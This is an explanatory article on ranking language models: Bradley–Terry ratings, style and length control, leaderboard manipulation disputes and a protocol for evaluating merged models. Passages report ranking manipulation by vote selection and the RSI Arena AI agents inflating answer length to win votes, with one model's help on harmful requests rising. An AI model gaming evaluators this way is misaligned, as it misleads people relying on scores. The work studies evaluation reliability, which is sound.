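*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) argues that plain averaging fails when models have taken different tests of differing difficulty. Suppose model A scores 90 on an easy test and 60 on a medium one, while model B scores 70 on the medium test and 40 on a hard one. A has the higher average, 75 to 55, although B did better on the only test they share.

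The paper's replacement is item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(a · (θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program estimates θ, b and a together from the right and wrong answers. Model B's estimated ability would then account for the harder tests it took, as long as enough models link the tests by having taken more than one of them.

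This improves comparisons of scores collected from different papers. It would have helped the Open LLM Leaderboard less, because every model there took the same six tests. It also can't distinguish memorised answers from reasoned ones, and in its basic form it gives each model only a single ability score. *AI Cartography* (2026) proves that two models can have the same total score and different abilities. For instance, one model might score 90 in mathematics and 50 in general knowledge, and another the reverse.

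*Beyond Arrow* (2026) proposes ranking by majority instead, so that one model ranks above another if it wins on more of the tests. A leaked test then counts as at most one win, however large the gain, so the ranking is much harder to distort by training on GSM8K alone. But this method ignores the size of every difference, so six tiny leads look like a clear victory. Majorities can also form cycles, as preferences can. The paper gives conditions on the test rankings under which majority voting produces a well-behaved order, and a way to check whether a benchmark meets them.

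Kearns addresses a different distortion, the effect of model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a single ability estimated from benchmark scores may mostly reflect size. Kearns's method accounts for size when estimating abilities, and it predicted scores on unseen tasks better than an earlier approach based on scaling laws. Adjusting for size matters when comparing a 7-billion-parameter model with one ten times larger, but it changes little between merges of the same size. Anyone with the weights of a merge and its parents can run them all on the same questions, and a table of separate test scores with error bars is then more useful than any of these single rankings.

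## Pairwise ratings and how they are computed

A pairwise rating needs only judgements about which of two answers is better, so it suits requests that have no single correct answer, such as help wording an apology. The best-known ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research group LMSYS started in 2023. Its operator later took the name LMArena and is now called Arena.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, describes a blind comparison in which two unnamed models answer a user's question side by side. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. Because users write their own prompts, there is no fixed test to leak, but different models face different questions and opponents. A plain win rate would favour models that happened to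 meet weak opponents, so the site needs to adjust for opponents' strength.

### Elo updates and the order of votes

The Arena first used the Elo system from chess. If R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings, A's expected score against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time, and a 200-point lead about 76 per cent. After each vote, the system updates the rating:

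new R_A = R_A + K · (result − E_A)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating change. With K = 32, a model rated 1,100 that beats one rated 1,000 gains 32 × 0.36, or 11.5 points, and its opponent loses the same amount. If the higher-rated model loses instead, it drops 20.5 points.

The final ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 and win one comparison each. If A wins first, the ratings become 1,016 and 984. A's expected score in the next comparison is then 0.546, so a loss lowers its rating by 17.5 points. It finishes at 998.5 and B at 1,001.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. Giving recent results more influence makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but the weights of a published model stay the same. A smaller K reduces the problem, but then a new model's rating takes longer to settle.

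### Fitting all the votes at once

The Arena later switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all votes together, so the order of the votes does not affect the ratings. With only two models, the fit is a single calculation. If A wins 64 of 100 votes, the difference in strength is log(64/36), or 0.575. Multiplying by 400/log(10), or about 174, converts this to the Elo scale and gives 100 points.

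*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a model's Arena rating as 400 times its strength plus a constant. The constant sets the rating of a reference model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, to 1,114. This formula gives the usual scale only if strengths are exponents of 10. If they are exponents of e, as in the paper's Bradley–Terry formula, a 100-point lead would mean winning only 56 per cent of the time.

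With more models, a program adjusts all the strengths until each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A and C split their 100 votes evenly. No set of strengths can reproduce all three results. The best fit puts A 23 points above B and B 23 points above C. This matches every model's total wins but misses each head-to-head result by about 7 percentage points.

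The fit also needs enough connections between models. A model that has won every vote has no finite rating, and the votes can't rank two groups of models against each other if no vote compares a model from one group with a model from the other.

The basic formula allows only wins and losses, so ties need their own rule. The Arena counts a decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model and a tie as one win for each model, so a tie is worth half a win. If A has 60 wins, 20 losses and 20 ties against B, its lead is 147 points. Dropping the ties would raise it to 191. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* models ties explicitly and reports a significantly better fit to the votes.

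A rating also needs a confidence interval, which shows how far the rating might be off because votes are limited. For two models, the standard error of the lead is about 174 / √(n · p(1 − p)), where n is the number of votes and p is the share that A won. With 64 wins in 100 votes, the lead is 100 points, plus or minus 71 at the usual 95 per cent level. With 10,000 votes and the same share of wins, the margin shrinks to 7 points.

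The Arena used to estimate these intervals by bootstrapping, or drawing many random samples from the recorded votes, refitting the ratings each time and measuring how much they vary. In July 2025 it switched to a much faster formula, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The published code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, includes a sample run on a public dataset of about 140,000 votes, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1,124 and an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. These intervals cover only chance variation in the votes. If most voters share a bias, more votes will narrow the interval around the biased rating.

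Since November 2025 the leaderboard has shown a rank spread next to each model's rank. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose entire interval is above its own, and its worst as one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. For example, three models with intervals of 1,495–1,505, 1,488–1,498 and 1,481–1,489 have rank spreads of 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, so the first and third are tied even though their intervals don't overlap. A tie on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

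### What moves votes besides quality

People often vote for the answer that looks better. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI judges rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Length is the strongest known influence on Arena votes, and formatting such as headings, bold text and lists has a smaller effect.

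Tone also affects ratings. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, used a Gemini model to sort Arena answers into five tones. Very positive answers, defined as enthusiastic and highly encouraging, beat neutral answers 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

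These win rates exaggerate the effect of tone because they don't account for which model wrote each answer, and stronger models may also be more cheerful. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the models, length and formatting, tone had a small effect compared with length, and emojis made almost no difference. Their categories also don't separate flattery from friendliness, so the study can't show how many votes flattery wins. Even so, controlling for style and tone together lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of the more restrained Claude 3.7.

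### Style control

Style control estimates the effect of style together with the models' strengths, so that it can be left out of the rating. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z values measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the program first divides the difference by the sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. It then rescales each measure so that the coefficients γ are comparable, and fits the coefficients and strengths to the votes at the same time. The leaderboard shows only the strengths, so a style-controlled rating estimates how a model would do if both answers had the same style.

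The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each measure a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, then when two models are equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56 per cent of votes, equivalent to a lead of about 43 points. The table shows how ranks on the overall leaderboard changed.

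| Model | No control | Length only | Length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

The accompanying text lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change. It rose only on hard prompts, from fourth to third.

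Style control can also remove some of the effect of real quality from the ratings. A worked explanation makes an answer to a mathematics question both longer and better, and the regression may attribute some of that improvement to length. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomised trials, which could separate the effects of length and quality. In August 2025 Arena went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings as the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

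### Model judges and length-controlled win rates

Collecting thousands of human votes for every checkpoint is impractical, so developers often use AI judges here too. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers, and a judge based on the same model estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Arena-Hard works similarly with 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that Arena-Hard's rankings agreed 98.6 per cent with the Arena's, and that testing a model cost $20.

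AI judges tend to favour long answers and answers with lists, and the order of the two answers can sway them. AlpacaEval randomises the order, but the original version did not adjust for length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this was easy to exploit. They compared the baseline model's normal answers with those it gave when told to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9 per cent, and the detailed ones 64.3 per cent.

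Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(d) + instruction term)

Here d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. Because tanh flattens out, the effect of extra length levels off. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline. Setting d to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, the same two prompts produced win rates of 41.9 and 51.6 per cent.

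Length control changed many ranks on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent. The biggest falls were among open models tuned with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues think developers may have exploited the judge's preference for length. That is plausible, but preference tuning often lengthens answers, so the models could also have become wordy unintentionally.

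A developer could exploit a crude length correction by cutting off a model's answers to the questions it handles badly, because the regression would then attribute the poor results to the answers' shortness. A penalty on large length coefficients makes this less effective.

Length control raised the correlation with Arena rankings from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for that improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). High correlations are also easier to get when the models range from very weak to very strong, so they don't show that a judge can tell two similar merges apart.

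Agreement with human votes also doesn't mean that a judge measures factual accuracy or safety. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation. Judges can still agree closely with the Arena, because style can sway both human voters and AI judges. In AlpacaEval, the judge may also favour the baseline because it recognises its own way of writing, and length control does not correct for that.

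### The Leaderboard Illusion and the operator's reply

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed about two million comparisons involving 243 models and accused the Arena of favouring a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of the analysis but promised several changes.

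The most serious charge concerned private testing, which let a developer test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. That score is partly luck, as it is when someone picks the best of many merges. Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. They identified the developers mainly by asking the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes get this wrong, as the Olmo models did, so the counts are estimates.

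How much this raises a score is disputed. The paper's simulation suggests a large gain, but the reported figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes came in.

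A rough calculation supports LMArena on the part of the advantage that comes from luck. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would be rated about 14 points too high. If the versions really differ, a developer can also use testing to find the one that voters like most, and fresh votes don't remove that advantage. LMArena considers such testing a useful service. But it gives a developer who can test 27 versions an advantage over one who can test only one, and the version that voters like most may not be the best for other purposes.

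Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, submitting the same Cohere image model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. As LMArena replied, the confidence intervals overlapped, and the gap was probably chance. But keeping the better of two such scores would still overstate a model's rating by about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is more than twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference in voter preference.

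The Llama 4 launch is clearer evidence that a leaderboard entry could mislead. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made clear that its experimental Maverick model was customised for human preference. The operator then added the downloadable Hugging Face version to the leaderboard.

LMArena also denied having an unstated policy, noting that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Those rules allowed anonymous testing before release (LMSYS, 2024). But LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules left this unclear.

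The dispute over data is partly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent. Another 41 models, which also had open training data or code, received 8.9 per cent. LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9 per cent, which is close to the paper's combined 38.6 per cent for the two groups. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. That explains the imbalance between companies, but those that received more data still have an advantage.

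To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three mixtures with different shares of that data. They then measured win rates against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard.

| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The relative gain of 112 per cent is large, but LMArena correctly pointed out that it comes from a fixed test with an AI judge, not from human votes. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help a model on Arena-like prompts. It is weaker evidence of overfitting, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test and would not measure a general improvement in conversation. But repeated prompts could add to the advantage. Of the December 2024 prompts that Cohere received, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January.

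Retiring a model can also distort the ratings. If users later ask for more code or more Russian, the retired model's rating still reflects the older prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the operator's code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The simulation doesn't measure how much the actual ratings were distorted.

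### How few votes can change the top ranks

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination is impossible, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to check the result. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two put one version of GPT-4 Turbo ahead of another. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because the Bradley–Terry model assigns them a very low probability.

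This result mainly shows that the two leaders were almost tied. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games also swapped the top two teams in an NBA dataset. MT-Bench, which uses 80 prepared questions, was much more stable. Changing its leader required dropping 92 of 3,355 expert votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this stability to careful questions and expert judges, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, so the gap at the top may have been wider. Rankings based on AI judges were no more stable overall than those based on people.

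*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, May 2026) used the same 57,477 votes but considered adding and reversing votes as well as removing them. Its method changed the leader by reversing 3 votes, removing 5 or adding 9. These are not always the smallest possible numbers, since Huang and colleagues had needed to remove only 2. The two teams may also have handled ties differently.

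A stricter test requires one model to overtake another by more than their confidence intervals. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd, this took 19 removals instead of 2, and across all seven datasets it took 13 times as many changes on average. The ranking as a whole was also much more stable than its top place. Thirty reversals, chosen to disrupt the ranking most, changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, and random changes had almost no effect.

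Rankings changed more when Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed a whole model. Deleting the most influential model and all its votes, 6.2 per cent of the total, changed the rank of 28 others, one of them by 10 places. This only partly supports the concern about retired models, because the Arena normally keeps their old votes.

The same method can guide deliberate manipulation. Moving a target model into or out of a group of top ranks took about 74 well-chosen votes on average, compared with 92 for an earlier method. An attacker on the real site would also have to recognise the anonymous models and get past the site's filters. A leaderboard with more votes would be harder to manipulate.

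### The Arena's present rules

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limit the leaderboard to publicly available foundation models entered by their developers. That probably excludes most merges made by individuals. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, which gives an interval of roughly ±22 points, and usually gets more. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

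Developers may still test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels, see the results privately and withdraw any version. If they later release one of these models, its score counts as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes for models tested alongside more than ten others. The current rule covers every model tested anonymously but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. Singh and colleagues also asked for every score to be published and for a limit on private versions, but Arena has adopted neither.

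Every comparison must include at least one public model, and at least a fifth must be between two public models. Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments, and Arena keeps a public list of retired models. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to votes from frequent pairings when it computes the ratings. It says this keeps the ratings unbiased however it chooses the pairs. The weighting corrects for unequal numbers of votes, but it can't show how a retired model would have handled newer prompts.

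Arena also filters votes before fitting the ratings. It limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10 per cent of votes, and discards conversations in which users try to find out a model's name. Since September 2025 it has excluded users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10 per cent of which it had been turning into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit, using the same approach as style control.

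## Which measure to use for a merged or tuned model

An average benchmark score and a pairwise rating can rank two models in opposite orders even if neither contains an error. A plain average weights every benchmark equally, whereas votes weight each skill by how often users need it. The risk of a misleading result is greatest when comparing a new model with its parents, which is the comparison that matters most to someone who merges or tunes models.

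### How both measures can be right

Suppose model A scores 90, 90 and 30 on three benchmarks and model B scores 72, 72 and 60. A has the higher average, 70 to 68. On a site where users vote, 80 per cent of prompts need the third skill. A wins 30 per cent of those comparisons and 60 per cent of the rest, so its overall share of wins is

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.36

On the Elo scale, this puts A about 100 points below B.

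Most of the disagreement between the two measures comes from the weights. If the third benchmark had 80 per cent of the weight in the average and the others 10 per cent each, A would score 42 and B 62.4, and both measures would favour B. The rest arises because vote share doesn't change in proportion to the gap in benchmark points. An 18-point lead puts A's vote share 10 percentage points above an even split, while a 30-point deficit puts it 20 below. If users needed each skill equally often, A would therefore win half of the votes, even though its plain average is higher.

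Users also differ in which models they prefer. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active Arena users and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones) averaged only 0.43 and ranged from −0.32 to 0.90. Each user cast few votes, so chance probably explains some of the disagreement, but an overall rating is still a rough guide to what a particular group of users will like.

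### How well benchmarks predict preferences

The most detailed study of this question, *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025), covers only four models. These were Meta's Llama 2 Chat models from 2023, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers ran them on 160 benchmarks. Paid annotators then compared each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each pair on a seven-point scale, and 2,104 people took part.

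Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human judgements. The main exceptions were human ratings on safety and two kinds of adversarial prompt, which tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Human ratings on open question answering and help with language showed little relation to most benchmarks. A regression on the benchmark scores gave fairly accurate predictions of the human ratings for a model left out of the fit.

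Four models are too few to support much more than this. Two unrelated measures would rank four models in the same order one time in 24. These four also differ mainly in size, so any two abilities that improve with size will correlate almost perfectly. The regression used about 150 predictors but was fitted on only three models, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn against over-interpreting it. The study is good evidence that benchmarks can distinguish a large model from a small one in the same family, but it doesn't cover two models of the same size.

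*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 more varied models that also had Arena ratings. Their mean scores on 44 tasks had a rank correlation of about 0.86 with the ratings. One task, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, reached 0.97 alone, but picking the best of 44 tasks using only 13 models overstates the correlation. Skill scores for numerical precision and graduate-level reasoning were only weakly related to the ratings. Two models with nearly identical ratings, 1,322 and 1,316, had clearly different strengths.

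Some single benchmarks predict preferences much less well. In *MixEval* (2024), the rank correlation with human preference was 0.50 for MATH and 0.28 for MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

The largest study, *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), used simulated preferences. Reward models scored the answers that 4,364 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard gave to the IFEval prompts. The study then measured how often the leaderboard's other five benchmarks, combined without special weights, put two models in the same order as a reward model for helpfulness. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the benchmarks agreed with one reward model on 54 per cent of pairs and with another on 48 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

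Weighting individual questions, with weights learned from smaller models, raised these figures to 78 and 62 per cent, so the benchmarks contained useful information that the plain average hid. But the reward models may have quirks that people don't share. The gap between the two results also suggests that the choice of reward model matters a great deal.

### Why close relatives are harder to compare

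A high correlation across many models is little help in comparing two similar ones. Suppose the ratings of a large group of models have a standard deviation of 100 points and a correlation of 0.95 with the models' averaged scores. The typical error in predicting a rating from an averaged score is then 100 · √(1 − 0.95²), or 31 points. For the difference between two models, the typical error is 31 · √2, or 44 points.

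If the averaged scores predict a gap of 100 points between two models, the predicted order is right about 99 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 55 per cent for a gap of 5 points, which would be typical of a merge and its parent. These figures assume that the prediction errors for the two models are independent. Related models may share some errors, which would make the predicted order more reliable, but tuning often changes things that benchmarks miss, such as length and tone. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that small subsets of a benchmark agree less with the full test when models are close, so shortening a benchmark to save time makes such models even harder to rank.

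The most direct evidence on models with a shared base comes from an October 2026 experiment described in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave ten AI agents the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model and six days to turn it into an assistant. All ten agents used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and six added preference tuning. People then compared the resulting models blind, and the researchers ran 20 benchmarks. They measured how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own instruct version each model had closed, taking the median over 12 benchmarks.

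Benchmark progress had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the style-controlled human ratings. Before style control, the ratings correlated at 0.95 with WildBench, in which an AI judge grades chat answers, but at only 0.10 with the mathematics competition AIME 2026. The model with the best AIME score ranked eighth of ten in the human ratings. It had learned to reason at such length that it sometimes ran out of tokens before answering.

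In a second round, the agents received the votes on their own models and three more days for training. This time the correlation was 0.30. Changes in benchmark progress and rating between the rounds had a correlation of −0.19. The model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained gained 172 rating points relative to NVIDIA's model but only 4 points of benchmark progress. Its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. MiniMax M3.1 Flash's model gained 68 rating points but lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because many answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring programs needed.

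With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. The −0.19 therefore doesn't prove that the changes were unrelated, and the fall from 0.72 to 0.30 could also be due to chance. The two individual cases are stronger evidence, because they show that a tuned model can improve on one measure while not changing or getting worse on the other.

Pairwise ratings can understate how often the better of two closely related models wins. A model's rating reflects its results against all opponents, and the Bradley–Terry model uses two ratings to forecast how often one model will beat the other, even if users have rarely compared them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested such forecasts on 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their 7,797 decisive comparisons, but results against shared opponents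 implied 60.3 per cent. For different versions of one model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times as large as the ratings implied, which would turn a forecast of 70 per cent into 76 per cent.

This is probably because voters compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ, so the better one wins more consistently. The effect falls to 1.19 if a tie counts as half a win, and correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues did not study merges separately, but a merge and its parent are also near-copies, so direct comparisons between them are better evidence than the difference between their ratings.

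### How the stages of Olmo 3 Think moved the scores

Tuning can raise some benchmark scores and lower others within a single project. The table shows scores that Ettinger and colleagues published for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think after each stage of post-training. The last row averages all 15 skill benchmarks they ran, including those not shown, but excludes AlpacaEval and safety.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
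|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| Mean of 15 skill benchmarks | 63.1 | 65.0 | 67.9 |

DPO raised the mean of the 15 scores by 1.9 points, although six of them fell. But the mean of MATH, IFEval, IFBench and MMLU fell by about 1.5 points, so a developer who looked only at those four would have rejected a model that AlpacaEval's AI judge clearly preferred.

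Noise between runs is too small to explain the changes from SFT to DPO. Each score is the mean of three runs, and the typical standard deviation between runs was 0.25 points for MATH, 0.88 for IFEval and 1.24 for AlpacaEval, so the standard error of a change is about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 points. All three changes were larger than 2.5 standard errors, but AlpacaEval's further rise of 1.5 points during reinforcement learning could be chance.

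The averaged score and judged comparisons diverged more clearly for the 32-billion-parameter model. For version 3.1, the team extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps. The mean of the same 15 benchmarks rose from 73.7 to 76.3, and IFBench alone rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The win rate had also been 69.1 after SFT, before DPO raised it to 78.6. The later version is the obvious choice for solving problems. The earlier one may be better for ordinary conversation, though an AI judge's verdicts on 805 instructions are only moderate evidence of what people would prefer.

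### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

A rating applies only to the exact model that people voted on. When Llama 4 came out in April 2025, the Arena had rated Meta's customised version of Maverick but not yet the downloadable one. The ratings of both versions could be accurate, but anyone who chose the downloadable weights because of the first rating was relying on votes for a different model that they couldn't get.

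Singh and colleagues pointed out that the leaderboard did not guarantee that a listed version matched the one a company offered to the public. With open weights, users can check which version a rating refers to, and they should check the settings as well as the name. In the *RSI Arena* experiment, one agent submitted the same weights five times, changing only the system prompt or the sampling settings, because these also affect the answers people see.

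### Judging a model by the preferences it learned

If the judge that compares a preference-tuned model with its parent resembles the one that labelled the training pairs, the win rate reflects everything the model learned from those labels, including their errors. Suppose tuning improved answer quality enough to add 0.1 to the log-odds of a win, and lengthened answers enough to add another 0.4 with a judge that favours longer answers. That judge would prefer the tuned model σ(0.5), or 62 per cent, of the time. A judge unaffected by length would prefer it only 52 per cent of the time.

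The model that scores the training data is often related to the one that judges the test. GPT-4o scored the answers in the Tülu 3 preference data, and a judge based on the related GPT-4 Turbo decides AlpacaEval comparisons. Switching to another company's judge may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the relation remained after controlling for accuracy. A model trained on one judge's verdicts may well resemble that judge and others like it.

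An AI judge can also be consistent without agreeing with people. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examined rankings in which a judge compares every model with one fixed opponent, as in AlpacaEval. On average, these rankings had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.90 with rankings from comparing all pairs, but only 0.48 with the Arena's human ranking. A tau of 0.48 means that about 74 per cent of model pairs were in the same order.

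Human votes are still a circular measure if the developer has trained on earlier votes. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer replies. Another chose checkpoints with a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, agreed with the votes about as well as answer length did. Eight of the ten agents nevertheless improved their style-controlled rating relative to NVIDIA's model, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. The agents probably learned something besides length, but they also had three more days to train, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the votes from that of the extra work.

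It can be reasonable to train a model on preferences and then measure preferences, since pleasing users is often the purpose. The result is more convincing when the test has less in common with the training data, with new prompts, judges who didn't label the training pairs, and some tasks with answers that a program can check. Safety needs a separate test. While the MiniMax-trained model was gaining votes, its score for giving useful help with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

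### A protocol for judging the result

1. Before testing, write down what the model is for and the smallest improvement that would justify using it. Record the exact weights, chat template, system prompt and sampling settings of every model.
2. Run the result and all its parents on the same benchmark questions, none of them used to choose the merge coefficient or checkpoint, and compare the models question by question. In *JevBench* (2026), this separated 172 of 210 pairs of models, while checking whether their confidence intervals overlapped separated only 153.
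3. Report every benchmark as well as the mean, and count unreadable answers separately. One *RSI Arena* model scored 2.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond because 1,504 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required last line.
4. Have people compare the result with its best parent blind, in random left–right order, on prompts from the intended use. If an AI judge does most of the work, check it against human votes on a sample of the same prompts.
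5. Record the length of both answers and report the win rate with and without a correction for length.
6. Give an error bar for each difference, and the number of votes, ties and models tried.

Testing a model on prompts from its intended use is worthwhile, because a general rating may not predict performance on a specialised task. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tested how well models predict the effects of changes at companies. The Arena's text leaderboard ordered only 60 per cent of 55 model pairs correctly for this task, while ranking the models by price ordered 67 per cent of pairs correctly.

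Comparisons between close relatives need more votes than most people expect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the approximate number of decisive votes as

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

where δ is the true win rate minus 0.5. This gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A win rate of 60 per cent needs about 263 votes, and one of 56 per cent about 731. Ties don't count towards these numbers. In Bakshi's data, 44 per cent of votes between versions of one model were ties, and at that rate 731 decisive votes would take about 1,300 comparisons.

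Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes. That is too few for closely related models, because with 50 votes the standard error of the win rate is 7 percentage points, more than the 6-point margin in the example. It is better to set δ to the smallest worthwhile improvement. With only 300 decisive votes, an evaluator can reliably detect a win rate of about 59 per cent or more. If the result is inconclusive, a smaller difference may still exist, so it would be wrong to report the models as equal.

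A simple check for length effects is to look separately at comparisons between answers of about equal length. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 57 per cent of decisive votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81 per cent when it was more than 6.7 times as long. If a tuned model wins only when its answers are much longer, asking the parent model for more detail might achieve the same result without tuning.

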